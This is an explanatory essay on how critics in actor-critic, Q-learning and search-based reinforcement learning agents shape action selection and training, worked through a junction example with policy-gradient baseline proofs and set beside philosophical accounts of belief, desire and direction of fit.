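# How critics enter action selection in actor-critic, Q-learning and search-based agents

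## Background: policies, returns and critics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent receives a numerical reward after each step but is not told which action would have been correct. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Because the consequences of an action may arrive many steps later, most of these agents include a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come.

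Some agents use the critic only to train a separate decision rule, and engineers can delete it when training ends, while other agents run the critic before every move. How an agent uses its critic determines how the critic's mistakes affect its behaviour. It also bears on a question from the philosophy of mind: whether the critic's estimate works only as a prediction, which succeeds by matching the world, or partly as a desire, which succeeds when the world comes to match it.

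### States, actions and returns

At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, which describes everything about its situation that is relevant to what happens next. The agent takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. In chess, the state is the position and the action is a move. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) applies the same scheme to a language model, where the state is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the main reward comes when the text is complete.

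The policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so that

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t).$$

A policy may be a lookup table or a neural network. When an algorithm trains the policy as a separate component alongside a critic, researchers call the policy the actor.

What the agent should maximise is the return, the total reward from a given moment onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

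The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, which gives the agent a small incentive to reach the reward sooner.

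A return is something that happens once, on one run. To say how good a state is, one needs the average over all the ways things might go from there, and that average depends on how the agent will behave. The value of a state under policy $\pi$ is therefore

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s],$$

the expected return from $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$ from then on. The value of an action fixes the first step as well:

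$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,G_t \;\big|\; a_t = a,\; s_t = s\,\big].$$

The difference between them is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s).$$

A small example shows how action values, state values and advantages differ. At a junction J, an agent can go left to room L for a reward of 6 or right to room R for a reward of 4. The run ends after the reward, and there is no discounting. The action values at J are therefore 6 for left and 4 for right under any policy, but the state value depends on the policy. If the agent goes each way half the time, $V(J) = 5$, and the advantages are +1 for left and −1 for right. If training raises the probability of left to 90 per cent, $V(J)$ rises to 5.8 and the advantages become +0.2 and −1.8, even though the rewards are the same. Weighted by the policy's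 probabilities, the advantages in a state always average zero, so if an action the policy sometimes takes has a positive advantage, another must have a negative one.

V and Q also differ in how an agent can use them to choose actions. An agent that knows only that $V(J) = 5$ cannot tell which way to turn, but one that knows the two action values can pick the action with the higher value. An agent that knows the values of the rooms, 6 and 4, can also choose, but only if it can work out that left leads to L and right to R. A critic that estimates V therefore needs either a separate policy or some model of where actions lead before it can guide a choice, while a critic that estimates Q can do so alone.

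### How training fits a critic

These definitions refer to exact expectations, which nobody can compute directly in a task of realistic size. A critic is a learned estimate of these expectations, for states or for actions. Murphy uses the word in its most common sense, for the value function in agents that also have an actor. A Q-function that picks actions without an actor also estimates these expectations, so it counts as a critic too.

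The simplest way to fit one is to let the agent run, wait for the end, add up the rewards, and move the estimate for each visited state some way towards the return that actually followed:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[G_t - V(s_t)].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. If it is 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the gap between the current estimate and the observed return. The estimate is a running average of returns, and the method is called Monte Carlo estimation because it averages over random samples. The estimate is noisy because a return is the sum of many rewards, each subject to chance. Two runs from the same state may give very different returns, so the estimate needs many runs to settle. Each update also has to wait until the run finishes.

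Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait. After a single step the agent knows one real reward and the state it has landed in, and the critic already has an estimate for that state. Adding the two gives a new target for the state the agent has just left. The gap between this target and the old estimate is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

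and the update rule is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\delta_t.$$

The error is positive when the step turned out better than the critic estimated and negative when it turned out worse. Bootstrapping means using the critic's estimate of a later state in place of the actual rewards that follow it.

Murphy works through an example that shows how the values spread. An agent moves along a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end. One exit pays 1, the other pays nothing, the discount factor is 0.9, and all estimates start at zero. The learning rule is a variant of the one above for action values, with a step size of 1. In the first run the agent eventually leaves the third square through the paying exit, and only the estimate for that last step changes, to 1. In the second run the estimate for the step from the second square to the third rises to 0.9. That step pays nothing itself,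 but it leads to a square where the critic's estimate is now 1. In the third run the estimate for the step from the first square rises to 0.81. Monte Carlo estimation would have credited all the steps at the end of the first run. Bootstrapping took three runs to do this, but it could update estimates before a run ended.

Between the two lies a family of compromises. The critic's target can include $n$ real rewards before an estimate takes over:

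$$\text{target} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \; + \; \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}).$$

Increasing $n$ in an $n$-step return makes the target less sensitive to the critic's errors but raises its variance, because the target includes more sampled rewards.

Inherited errors can prevent a critic from converging. When the critic is a table with one entry per state, temporal-difference learning converges on the right values under fairly mild conditions. It may not converge when the critic is a function that shares parameters between states and the experience comes from a policy other than the one being evaluated. The classic demonstration, which Murphy reproduces, has seven states and no rewards. Every true value is zero, and the critic could represent this exactly by setting its parameters to zero, but the updates drive them towards infinity.

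Practical critics are nearly always neural networks, so they do share parameters. The update changes the network's weights $w$ in proportion to their effect on the estimate,

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\delta_t\,\nabla_w V_w(s_t),$$

and a correction for one state shifts the estimates for others that resemble it. This is what lets a critic say anything useful about states the agent has never visited. It is also an easy way for it to be wrong about them.

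In language model training, the critic is a network that reads a partial answer and estimates the reward to come. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the standard routine, in which the algorithm refits the critic after each batch of sampled answers by minimising the squared difference between its estimates and the returns computed from that batch. The reward model, a second network that serves as a proxy for answer quality, stays fixed meanwhile because it defines the task. The critic needs continual refitting because it estimates the return under the current policy, which keeps changing.

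How quickly a critic learns depends on which property of its predictions is measured. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tracks a language-model critic whose average prediction started at −5.5 and reached the average return within about 20 training steps. The spread of its predictions kept narrowing long after that. At step 200 the critic could already rank attempts, but its values did not yet work as probabilities. The average is evidently easier to learn, and a critic that matches the general level of reward can still misjudge a particular state. It can also rank options sensibly when its values are poorly scaled.

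### Training and deployment

Training is the period in which an algorithm changes the agent's parameters. Deployment is the use of the agent afterwards, normally with the parameters fixed. A deployed agent needs only the components that compute its next action, so the rewards, the stored experience and the code that calculated the updates can be removed. Whether the critic can also be removed depends on the agent's design.

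A Q-learning agent learns action values and no separate policy, so deleting the critic would leave it with no way to act. An agent with an actor is in a different position. *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026), a paper from particle physics, trains a small transformer as the actor and a separate network as the critic. The critic's estimate enters the calculation of the advantage during training, and by that route alone affects the actor's parameters. Once those parameters are fixed, removing the critic changes none of the action probabilities. (Some designs give the actor and critic a common network with two outputs. Engineers can then discard the critic's output, but the layers underneath carry traces of its training.)

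Some developers plan from the start to deploy the agent without its critic, so they train the critic on information that the deployed agent will not have. In *EVOL* (2026), which recommends what a student should study next, the critic receives a simulated student's knowledge at each step of training, while the actor receives only the student's initial knowledge. The finished system produces a whole study plan by calling the actor, without a simulator. *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026) uses the same arrangement for a walking robot. The actor takes only signals available on the deployed machine, and the critic takes privileged inputs that exist only in training. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic can use any privileged signal that depends on the state and still leave estimates of the policy gradient, the direction in which training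 moves the actor, unbiased (correct on average). These critics could not help choose actions at deployment even if they were kept, because their inputs would be missing.

With language models, discarding the critic has been more a matter of habit. Liu and colleagues observed in 2023 that most researchers and engineers deployed only the policy after training with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and often did not save or release the critic. Liu's team kept the critic and used it to guide a search through possible continuations of the text.

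*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reverses the usual division of labour between actor and critic. The actor learns only to imitate recorded behaviour, without rewards or information from the critic, and developers then freeze it. At deployment, the actor proposes several candidate actions and the critic ranks them, so any improvement over plain imitation must come from the critic's choice among the candidates.

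### Four roles and one misjudged room

Critics can enter action selection in four ways. A critic can serve as a baseline, an estimate that the training algorithm subtracts from the observed return before updating the actor, which makes the updates less erratic. It can also supply gradients that training uses to shift the actor's output towards actions of higher estimated value. In greedy choice, the agent computes the critic's value for every available action and takes the action with the highest value. An agent that searches through possible futures can use the critic as a leaf evaluator, which scores the states where the search stops.

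The agents are easier to compare if they all use the same critic, with one bad estimate left over from training. In the junction J example, this critic correctly values room L at 6 but values room R at 7, although R's reward is only 4. The agent may have seldom entered R, and the network may have generalized from similar rooms with higher rewards. Moving from J to either room gives no reward, and there is still no discounting, so the critic's action values at J equal its values for the rooms.

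| Action at J | True return | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Left, to L | 6 | 6 |
| Right, to R | 4 | 7 |

The error is larger than the real difference between the rooms, and it reverses their order. Further visits to R during training would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, one reward of 4 lowers the estimate from 7 to 6.7, and a second lowers it to 6.43. At deployment, the parameters are fixed, so the error would remain. The comparison uses the critic's estimates from the table, without further updates.

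Some agents have no short list of actions to choose from. A robot may have to set a steering angle or the force of a motor, and the slope of the critic's estimate then becomes important. For these agents, let the action at J be a number $a$ that runs from 0 (right) to 1 (left), with

$$\text{true return} = 4 + 2a, \qquad \text{critic's estimate} = 7 - a.$$

These formulas match the table at the two ends. Between them, steering further left raises the true return but lowers the critic's estimate. At the midpoint, $a = 0.5$, the true return is 5 and the estimate is 6.5.

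If the room on the left is better but the critic ranks the room on the right higher, whether the agent goes right depends on how it uses the critic to select actions.

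## What would make a value estimate like a desire

An agent that turns right at the junction because its critic overrates the room there is acting on a false estimate. People often act on false beliefs, so this alone does not make the estimate resemble a desire. Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit, meaning that a belief should match the world, whereas the world should match a desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is true if the world is as the person believes, while a desire is neither true nor false but is satisfied when the world becomes as the person wants.

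A critic is like a desire to the extent that it plays the roles that philosophers use to identify desires. It may play only some of these roles, and none of them implies that the agent is conscious.

### The shopper and the detective

Most discussions start from a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which Frost quotes in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he cannot correct it by changing the list. If the detective's record has butter on it and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it.

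*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) describes a grocery list that can serve either as a shopping list or as an inventory. Similarly, if a critic assigns a room the value 7, that number could be a forecast of reward or a target. To tell which, one has to look at how the rest of the agent uses the number and what happens to it when the reward turns out to be 4.

In Anscombe's example, the man's shopping list expresses an intention if he wrote it and an order if his wife did. Later philosophers replaced these with desires, and Frost objects that this changes the point. Anscombe compared a false record, which is a state, with a botched purchase, which is an event. Desires fit the example less well than intentions do, because a desire can go unfulfilled without anyone making a mistake. Someone who wants rain tomorrow and gets a dry day has done nothing wrong.

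### When the evidence goes against a state

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) distinguishes belief from desire by what each tends to do, rather than in terms of mistakes. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes the central passage. Someone who believes that a cup is full, and then perceives it as not full, tends to lose the belief. Someone who desires that the cup be full, and has the same perception, tends to keep the desire, which disposes them to fill the cup.

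This is a functional account, which identifies a state by its causes and effects. It is attractive for thinking about machines because we can find out what a program's stored numbers do without knowing what it is like to be the program.

Frost finds three separate dispositions in Smith's account of mental states: giving way to contrary evidence, persisting despite it, and moving the state's owner to act. In this account, beliefs give way, while desires persist and move their owner to act. Frost points out that this doesn't rule out a state that both gives way to evidence and moves its owner to act, which philosophers call a "besire". A critic that keeps learning while it picks the agent's actions has both of these dispositions.

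Sobel and Copp argue that Smith's account fails on either reading of "perception". Perceiving *that* the cup is not full already involves believing that it is not full, so on this reading the account is circular. Smith's wording avoids the circularity, because a perception *with the content* that the cup is not full can be a mere appearance, which its owner may not trust. But people often dismiss appearances. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles ahead on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, so the account wrongly implies that the driver doesn't believe this.

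They add cases of stubborn belief. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it will not rain. Nicole is equally sure that God exists, although she grants that evil makes it appear otherwise. By Smith's test, neither would have a belief, only something more like a wish.

A fair-weather fan raises the opposite problem. Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but she stops wanting this when they start losing. By Smith's test, her desire looks like a belief that they will win. One might reply that Sue really wants to support whichever team wins. Sobel and Copp answer that she can do that only by forming a desire that a particular team win, and that this is the desire she loses. Smith suggests identifying desires in some difficult cases by the bets a person would take, but that doesn't help here, because Sue wants her team to beat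 its opponents in a fair contest, and no lottery can award that as a prize.

They argue that two repairs also fail. Smith could require that the person treat the perception as evidence against p, but treating something as evidence already means having a belief about it. Alternatively, Smith could let the opposing state be any state with the content "not p". Then intentions would count as beliefs, since a new desire not to visit Paris tends to end the intention to go. Some desires would also count as beliefs, since a person who becomes content with never having seen Paris tends to stop wanting to see it.

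The circularity matters to anyone who hopes to define belief by its tendency to give way. When comparing critics, we can avoid this problem by taking beliefs and desires as already understood and asking which of their roles a piece of software plays. The comparison also has an advantage over the human case, because the training code specifies exactly what counts as disagreement (the gap between the estimate and its target) and how far the estimate moves in response. Engineers can compute that gap without first deciding whether an observed return is a belief.

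A single test is unlikely to show whether a critic's value estimate is like a desire. Fred's belief resists evidence and Sue's desire collapses under it, so how an estimate responds to evidence does not settle the question. Sobel and Copp allow that beliefs and desires may differ in function, but they expect the true account to be "more ramified and subtle" than a single contrast. They mention, for example, the different parts that beliefs and desires play in inference.

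### One state in both roles

Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, defends the idea by going back to normative terms, that is, to what people ought to do or have reason to do. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes the resulting definition of desire and builds on it. On this definition, a state is a desire that P if P's being false means that the state gives its owner a subjective reason to make P true. (A subjective reason is, roughly, a reason from the person's own point of view.)

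The definition handles the cases of Fred and Sue well. Fred's conviction gives him no reason to keep it from raining, however stubbornly he holds it. Sue's support, while it lasts, gives her a reason to help the 49ers win if she can. The definition depends on the kind of reason a state provides while it exists, not on how easily evidence can remove that state.

Sobel and Copp had already raised an objection to normative accounts in general. If beliefs and desires ought to respond to the world differently, some underlying difference between them must explain why. They compare murder, which is wrong because of further facts about the killings that count as murder. Gregory's definition raises the same question of why one state, and not another, gives its owner a reason to act. Applying the definition to critics adds another difficulty, because asking whether a value estimate gives a program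 a subjective reason assumes that programs have reasons. Anyone who doubts that critics are desire-like will probably doubt that too.

Gregory's later defence is easier to use. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* treats direction of fit as a contrast between two roles a state can play, rather than between two kinds of state. One role is to be sensitive to evidence, and the other is to motivate. Gregory holds that desires play both, because wanting to do something is believing that one has a reason to do it. A person offered a spare plane ticket to China will consider the sights, the food and the weather in deciding whether they want to go, much as one considers evidence in deciding what to believe.

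A single state could not coherently play the roles of both belief and desire toward the same proposition p. It would have to cease when the agent learned that p was false, but also persist so that the agent would make p true. Gregory avoids this conflict by assigning the roles to different propositions. The state represents it as true that there is a reason to go, and it represents the person's going as something to be made true.

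The same separation clarifies what a critic's estimate could be a desire *for*. An estimate of 7 for turning right relates to two propositions, that turning right will yield 7 and that the agent turns right. The estimate can respond to evidence about the reward while pushing the agent towards the action. If it worked as a desire that the return be 7, a reward of 4 would make the agent try to close the gap. Instead, the update rules in the Background lower the estimate. Whatever is desire-like about the estimate must therefore lie in its push towards the action. One can accept this without accepting that human desires are beliefs about reasons. Peter Carruthers goes further in *Pleasure and Desire* and denies that desires have world-to-mind fit at all.

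Millikan had reached a similar position from biology. She calls a representation directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it to produce the state of affairs it represents, as a blueprint guides a builder. A representation is descriptive if the world must be as it represents for whatever uses it to succeed in the way it was designed to. For example, when someone goes to the hall closet for an umbrella to stay dry, their belief that there is an umbrella in the closet must be true for the plan to work as intended.

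Some representations both describe a situation and direct action. Millikan called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call brings her chicks to her and does its job only if there is food there, so it describes the food and directs the chicks. The call leads directly to the action, so the chicks do not need to form a belief that food is present, retrieve a desire to eat, and reason from the two to a decision. A honeybee's dance works the same way, directing other bees to nectar.

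Millikan holds that such a state is simpler than either a belief or a desire, rather than a combination of the two. An animal that stores facts it has no immediate use for must also be able to combine them with goals later, which takes more machinery than following a call. Human intentions may be another case, since an intention to go to Paris both directs the person and gives them something to plan around. The intention's descriptive and directive contents are the same, namely that the person goes to Paris, but the two contents differ in the hen's call and in the estimate for turning right.

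Like the chicks, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action has no separate component that holds a goal and combines it with the estimate by reasoning. The program compares the numbers and acts on the largest. Whether the estimate has a directive function in Millikan's sense depends on its history, because she defines a thing's function as what earlier instances of it did that explains why there are more of them. Training keeps the settings that reduce prediction error, which supports a descriptive function. The case for a directive function would have to come from elsewhere, such as engineers reusing a design because its critic picks good actions.

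However, the category may be too wide to help. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations both describe and direct, then the main theories that derive content from function, including Millikan's, imply that *all* representations do. On that view, every critic would do both, and the label would not distinguish a critic that selects actions from one that only stabilizes training.

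Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, offers a narrower standard. Ward distinguishes states that carry information from states that shape what a system does, and allows that one state can do both. A directive representation must shape behaviour and also be able to help bring about an outcome through different behaviours as conditions vary. A motor neuron that makes a muscle contract does not meet this standard because it is only a trigger.

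By this standard, how closely a value estimate resembles a desire depends largely on what the critic evaluates. Raising the value of "right" at one junction makes a greedy agent more likely to turn right there, which looks close to a trigger. A high value for a room could lead a planning agent to that room by whatever route is open, which comes nearer to what Ward requires.

### Three questions for any critic

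These arguments point to three things worth finding out about a critic:

1. When the estimate and the outcome disagree, which one changes?
2. Does the critic have control at action time?
3. Does it have influence through training?

The question about disagreement comes from Anscombe and Smith. The other two concern the power to move the agent, which Smith and Gregory both count as part of desire. These two are separate because a critic can affect behaviour in two ways.

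A critic has control at action time if changing its estimate now, with all else fixed, would change what the agent does now. Write $\hat q$ for the critic's estimates and $\theta$ for everything else the agent uses to choose. In a state $s$, the critic has control if there is some alternative set of estimates $\hat q'$ for which

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s;\, \hat q', \theta) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid s;\, \hat q, \theta).$$

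A value estimate can make a difference to action even if only some changes to it would change what the agent does. A greedy agent that compares 7 for right with 6 for left will still turn right if the 7 drops to 6.5, but will turn left if it drops to 5.5. Gregory makes a similar allowance for people, comparing desire to beer, which has the power to inebriate but does not always do so. A smoker may really want to quit and still not be moved to.

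A critic has influence through training if changing its estimate would change the policy that training produces. Let $\pi^{\text{end}}[\hat q]$ be the policy at the end of training when the critic's estimates at some earlier point were $\hat q$. The critic has influence if, for some $\hat q'$,

$$\pi^{\text{end}}[\hat q'] \neq \pi^{\text{end}}[\hat q].$$

To test this, an engineer would alter the estimates partway through training, let training continue, and compare the resulting policies. The comparison needs care because training is random, and an altered estimate might change the outcome of one run without changing the average over many runs.

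Two agents from the Background show that a critic can have either control or influence without the other. In *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space*, the critic only helps to train the actor, so it has influence but not control. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses its critic only to rank the proposals of an actor that learned without it, which gives the critic control but not influence.

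The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a related distinction between structuring and triggering causes, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with thirst. A standing desire to quench one's thirst, together with a belief about how to do it, is a structuring cause because it sets a person up to get a drink when they become thirsty. The thirst is the triggering cause. A critic that has trained an actor resembles a structuring cause, because it helped set up the actor to take a given action in a given state. The resemblance is loose, since the thirsty person still has the desire, whereas engineers may have already deleted the critic.

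Most of the accounts above give control more weight than influence, because they treat a desire as something that moves its owner while the owner has it. The reward theory of desire, which ties desire to reward's role in learning, gives more weight to influence.

### While learning continues, and after it stops

Asking which one changes cannot settle the matter alone, because the answer is the same for every critic during learning. Training fits all critics to reward data, and neither the Monte Carlo rule nor the temporal-difference rule contains a term for what the agent does with the estimate. A critic that decides every move and a critic that never affects a move would make the same correction after the same lower-than-predicted reward, so both would pass Smith's test for a belief.

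Passing the test does not require accuracy. Bootstrapping can make an estimate less accurate by revising it to fit another estimate that is false, but the estimate is still what changes. A person can similarly revise a belief to fit a second belief that happens to be false.

Sometimes the return changes too. An estimate of 5.8 for the junction is too high while the agent turns each way half the time, but it becomes correct when training raises the probability of turning left to 90 per cent. The world has come to match the estimate, as it would for a satisfied desire. Yet if the actor learned from the rewards alone, it would have improved in the same way whatever the critic had estimated. The match therefore doesn't show that the estimate caused the change, just as a wish can come true without causing anything. The questions about control and influence are needed to find out whether it did.

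When engineers freeze the parameters for deployment, the answer about disagreement changes. A disappointing reward now leaves the estimate where it was. What this means for the agent depends on whether the critic has control:

| Critic | When the outcome contradicts the estimate | Effect on the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, with control | The estimate changes | Immediate |
| Learning, without control | The estimate changes | Only through later changes to the policy, if any |
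| Frozen, with control | The estimate stays the same | Immediate |
| Frozen, without control | The estimate stays the same | None |

A frozen critic that controls action selection fits Smith's description of a desire well, because it persists against the evidence and moves the agent to act. But when someone who wants a full cup sees that it is empty, the desire remains and the sight prompts them to fill it, whereas the frozen estimate remains because nobody is running the code that would correct it. A printed road map also stays the same after a bridge collapses, and drivers may keep following it, but it is still a description of the roads and is now out of date.

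Smith's and Millikan's accounts differ on whether a frozen critic is still descriptive. Smith's test concerns a state's present dispositions, and freezing removes the critic's disposition to give way to contrary evidence. Millikan's concerns what a state is for, which depends on its history, and switching off the update rule does not change that history. On Millikan's account, a frozen critic remains descriptive because the agent still needs the estimate to be correct to succeed in the way its designers planned. Fred's case favours Millikan, since his failure to respond to the clouds does not turn his belief into a wish.

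There is also some doubt about which system has the disposition to give way to evidence. During training, a separate piece of code, the optimiser, computes the error and changes the critic's parameters. The critic gives way to evidence if the optimiser counts as part of it, but the network alone only turns inputs into estimates, both before and after the freeze. The question about disagreement therefore has a clear answer only once we specify whether the system includes the optimiser and whether the optimiser is running.

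Freezing also stops the critic from influencing the actor through further training, although the actor keeps the effects of earlier training. It doesn't change how value estimates control action selection. An agent that compares an estimate of 7 for turning right with 6 for the alternative will turn right, collect 4, and turn right again the next time it reaches the junction.

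## The critic as a baseline, and why the expected policy gradient does not depend on it

An agent whose critic overrates room R can still learn to turn left if the training algorithm uses the critic only as a baseline. The critic's error changes individual updates, but its effect cancels out when we average over the actions the agent might have taken.

### The policy gradient and the proof

Let $\theta$ be the actor's parameters and $J(\theta)$ the expected return of a run. Policy gradient methods move $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. Without discounting, that direction is

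$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Moving the parameters in the direction of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, called the score, makes the chosen action more likely. The formula weights each action's score by the return that followed. If all returns are positive, every sampled action's probability is pushed up, and the better actions gain on the others only because their pushes are larger.

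There is no critic in this formula. REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this kind, applies it directly to sampled runs. It works on average, but its updates are very noisy, and the usual remedy is to replace $G_t$ with $G_t - b(s_t)$, where the baseline $b$ may be any function of the state. To see what this does to the expected update, take one state $s$ and average the subtracted part over the policy's actions:

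$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]
&= \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
&= b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} \\
&= b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
&= b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
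&= b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the average written as a sum over actions. In the second, $b(s)$ moves outside the sum because it is the same for every action, and the derivative of the logarithm becomes a fraction whose denominator cancels the probability multiplying it. The remaining sum of gradients equals the gradient of the summed probabilities, which is zero because they add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is. The same holds in every state the agent visits.

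The proof holds even if $b$ is inaccurate. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that, for language models too, a badly fitted critic leaves the policy gradient unbiased but may make it noisier. However, the proof requires $G_t$ to be the full observed return, so it does not cover agents that replace later rewards with the critic's own estimates.

### Four baselines at the junction

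Suppose the agent at junction J has one parameter $\theta$, the log-odds of going left. The probability of left is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so a 50/50 policy has $\theta = 0$. The score is $1-p$ for a left turn and $-p$ for a right turn, which at 50/50 gives 0.5 and −0.5. With no baseline, a left turn gives a sampled gradient of $6 \times 0.5 = 3$ and a right turn gives $4 \times (-0.5) = -2$. The average is 0.5, so the expected update raises the probability of left.

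The inaccurate critic values L at 6 and R at 7, so it values J at 6.5 under this policy, but the true value is 5.

| Baseline | Gradient after a left turn | Gradient after a right turn | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 6.25 |
| 5 (true value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6.5 (misjudged critic) | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 105 | −49.5 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 2,500 |

For any policy, the expected gradient is $p(1-p)(6-4)$, where $6-4$ is the difference between the returns the agent actually collects. The critic's estimate of 7 does not appear in the gradient, so the critic's error about R, however large, cannot push this agent toward R in expectation.

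The variance does depend on the baseline. At this junction it is

$$p(1-p)\,(b - b^*)^2, \qquad b^* = 4p + 6(1-p).$$

The best baseline $b^*$ weights each return by the probability of the *other* action. At 50/50 this equals the state value, 5. But if the agent goes left 90 per cent of the time, $b^*$ is 4.2 and the state value is 5.8. Most of the noise then comes from the rare right turns, because their score of −0.9 is nine times the size of a left turn's. The best baseline is therefore close to the return for turning right.

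Peter Dayan found this formula for two actions in 1990. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive it again and trace the earlier history. Richard Sutton proposed the average reward as a baseline in 1984 without analytical justification. Ronald Williams then proved that a baseline adds no bias, but found no reason to prefer one baseline to another. Weaver and Tao justified Sutton's choice for long-running tasks by showing that the best constant baseline approaches the average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In their three-state test problem, the best constant baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 and very close to the average reward at 0.99.

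### Baselines that depend on the action

Using an action value as the baseline instead of a state value can change the expected gradient, even though an action value predicts the return more closely. The baseline $b(s,a)$ then varies from one action to the next, so it cannot move outside the sum in the second line of the proof. For example, if the algorithm subtracts the exact action values at the junction, 6 and 4, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing.

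Errors in the critic now matter too. The inaccurate critic's values, 6 and 7, give differences of 0 and −3 and an expected gradient of 0.75, which pushes the agent left harder than it should. If the critic instead underrated R at 1, the differences would be 0 and 3, and the expected gradient would be −0.75. The agent would learn to turn right because the worse room turned out better than the critic's low estimate.

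The remedy is to add back what the subtraction removed:

$$\big(G - b(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \; + \; \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s,a')\big].$$

At the junction, the extra term is −0.25 for the critic that overestimates R and 1.25 for the one that underestimates it, and both totals are again 0.5.

Several research groups built corrected baselines of this kind and reported large gains. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, tested where the gains came from. They split the variance of the gradient into parts due to the states visited, the action sampled in each state, and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the sampled action. On simulated robots trained with full returns, that part was much smaller than the part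 due to what happened afterwards, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped little. Learned baselines did no better with the action as an input than without it.

Tucker and colleagues then read the code released with three of the earlier papers. The code differed from the published methods in small ways that added bias but reduced variance, and these differences explained the reported improvements. They got a real improvement more simply, by giving an ordinary state-value critic information about the time left in the task.

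Venkatraman and colleagues explain that a baseline may still use information outside the state, as long as that information is independent of the current action, given the state. A reference answer to a maths problem meets this condition, but later tokens in the same response and the reward it eventually earns do not. They trained a language model of about four billion parameters on reasoning tasks in four set-ups, and a critic with extra information gave the best results in each. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic saw the solved grid and the policy did not. The policy learned from full returns throughout, so the solution could affect it only through the baseline.

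### The same average update, a different path

The proof concerns the average update at fixed policy parameters. But training applies sampled updates one after another, and each update changes the policy that produces the next sample.

With a baseline of 105 and a learning rate of 0.1, one left turn moves the log-odds of left from 0 to −4.95, which cuts its probability from 50 per cent to 0.7 per cent, even though left is the better choice. One right turn instead raises that probability to 99.4 per cent. The log-odds still rise by 0.05 on average, as they do with a baseline of 5. But probability is not a linear function of log-odds, so the average probability of left after one update is 50.03 per cent with the baseline of 105 and 51.25 per cent with the baseline of 5. Two agents with these baselines therefore have different expected returns after one update, despite having the same expected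 gradient.

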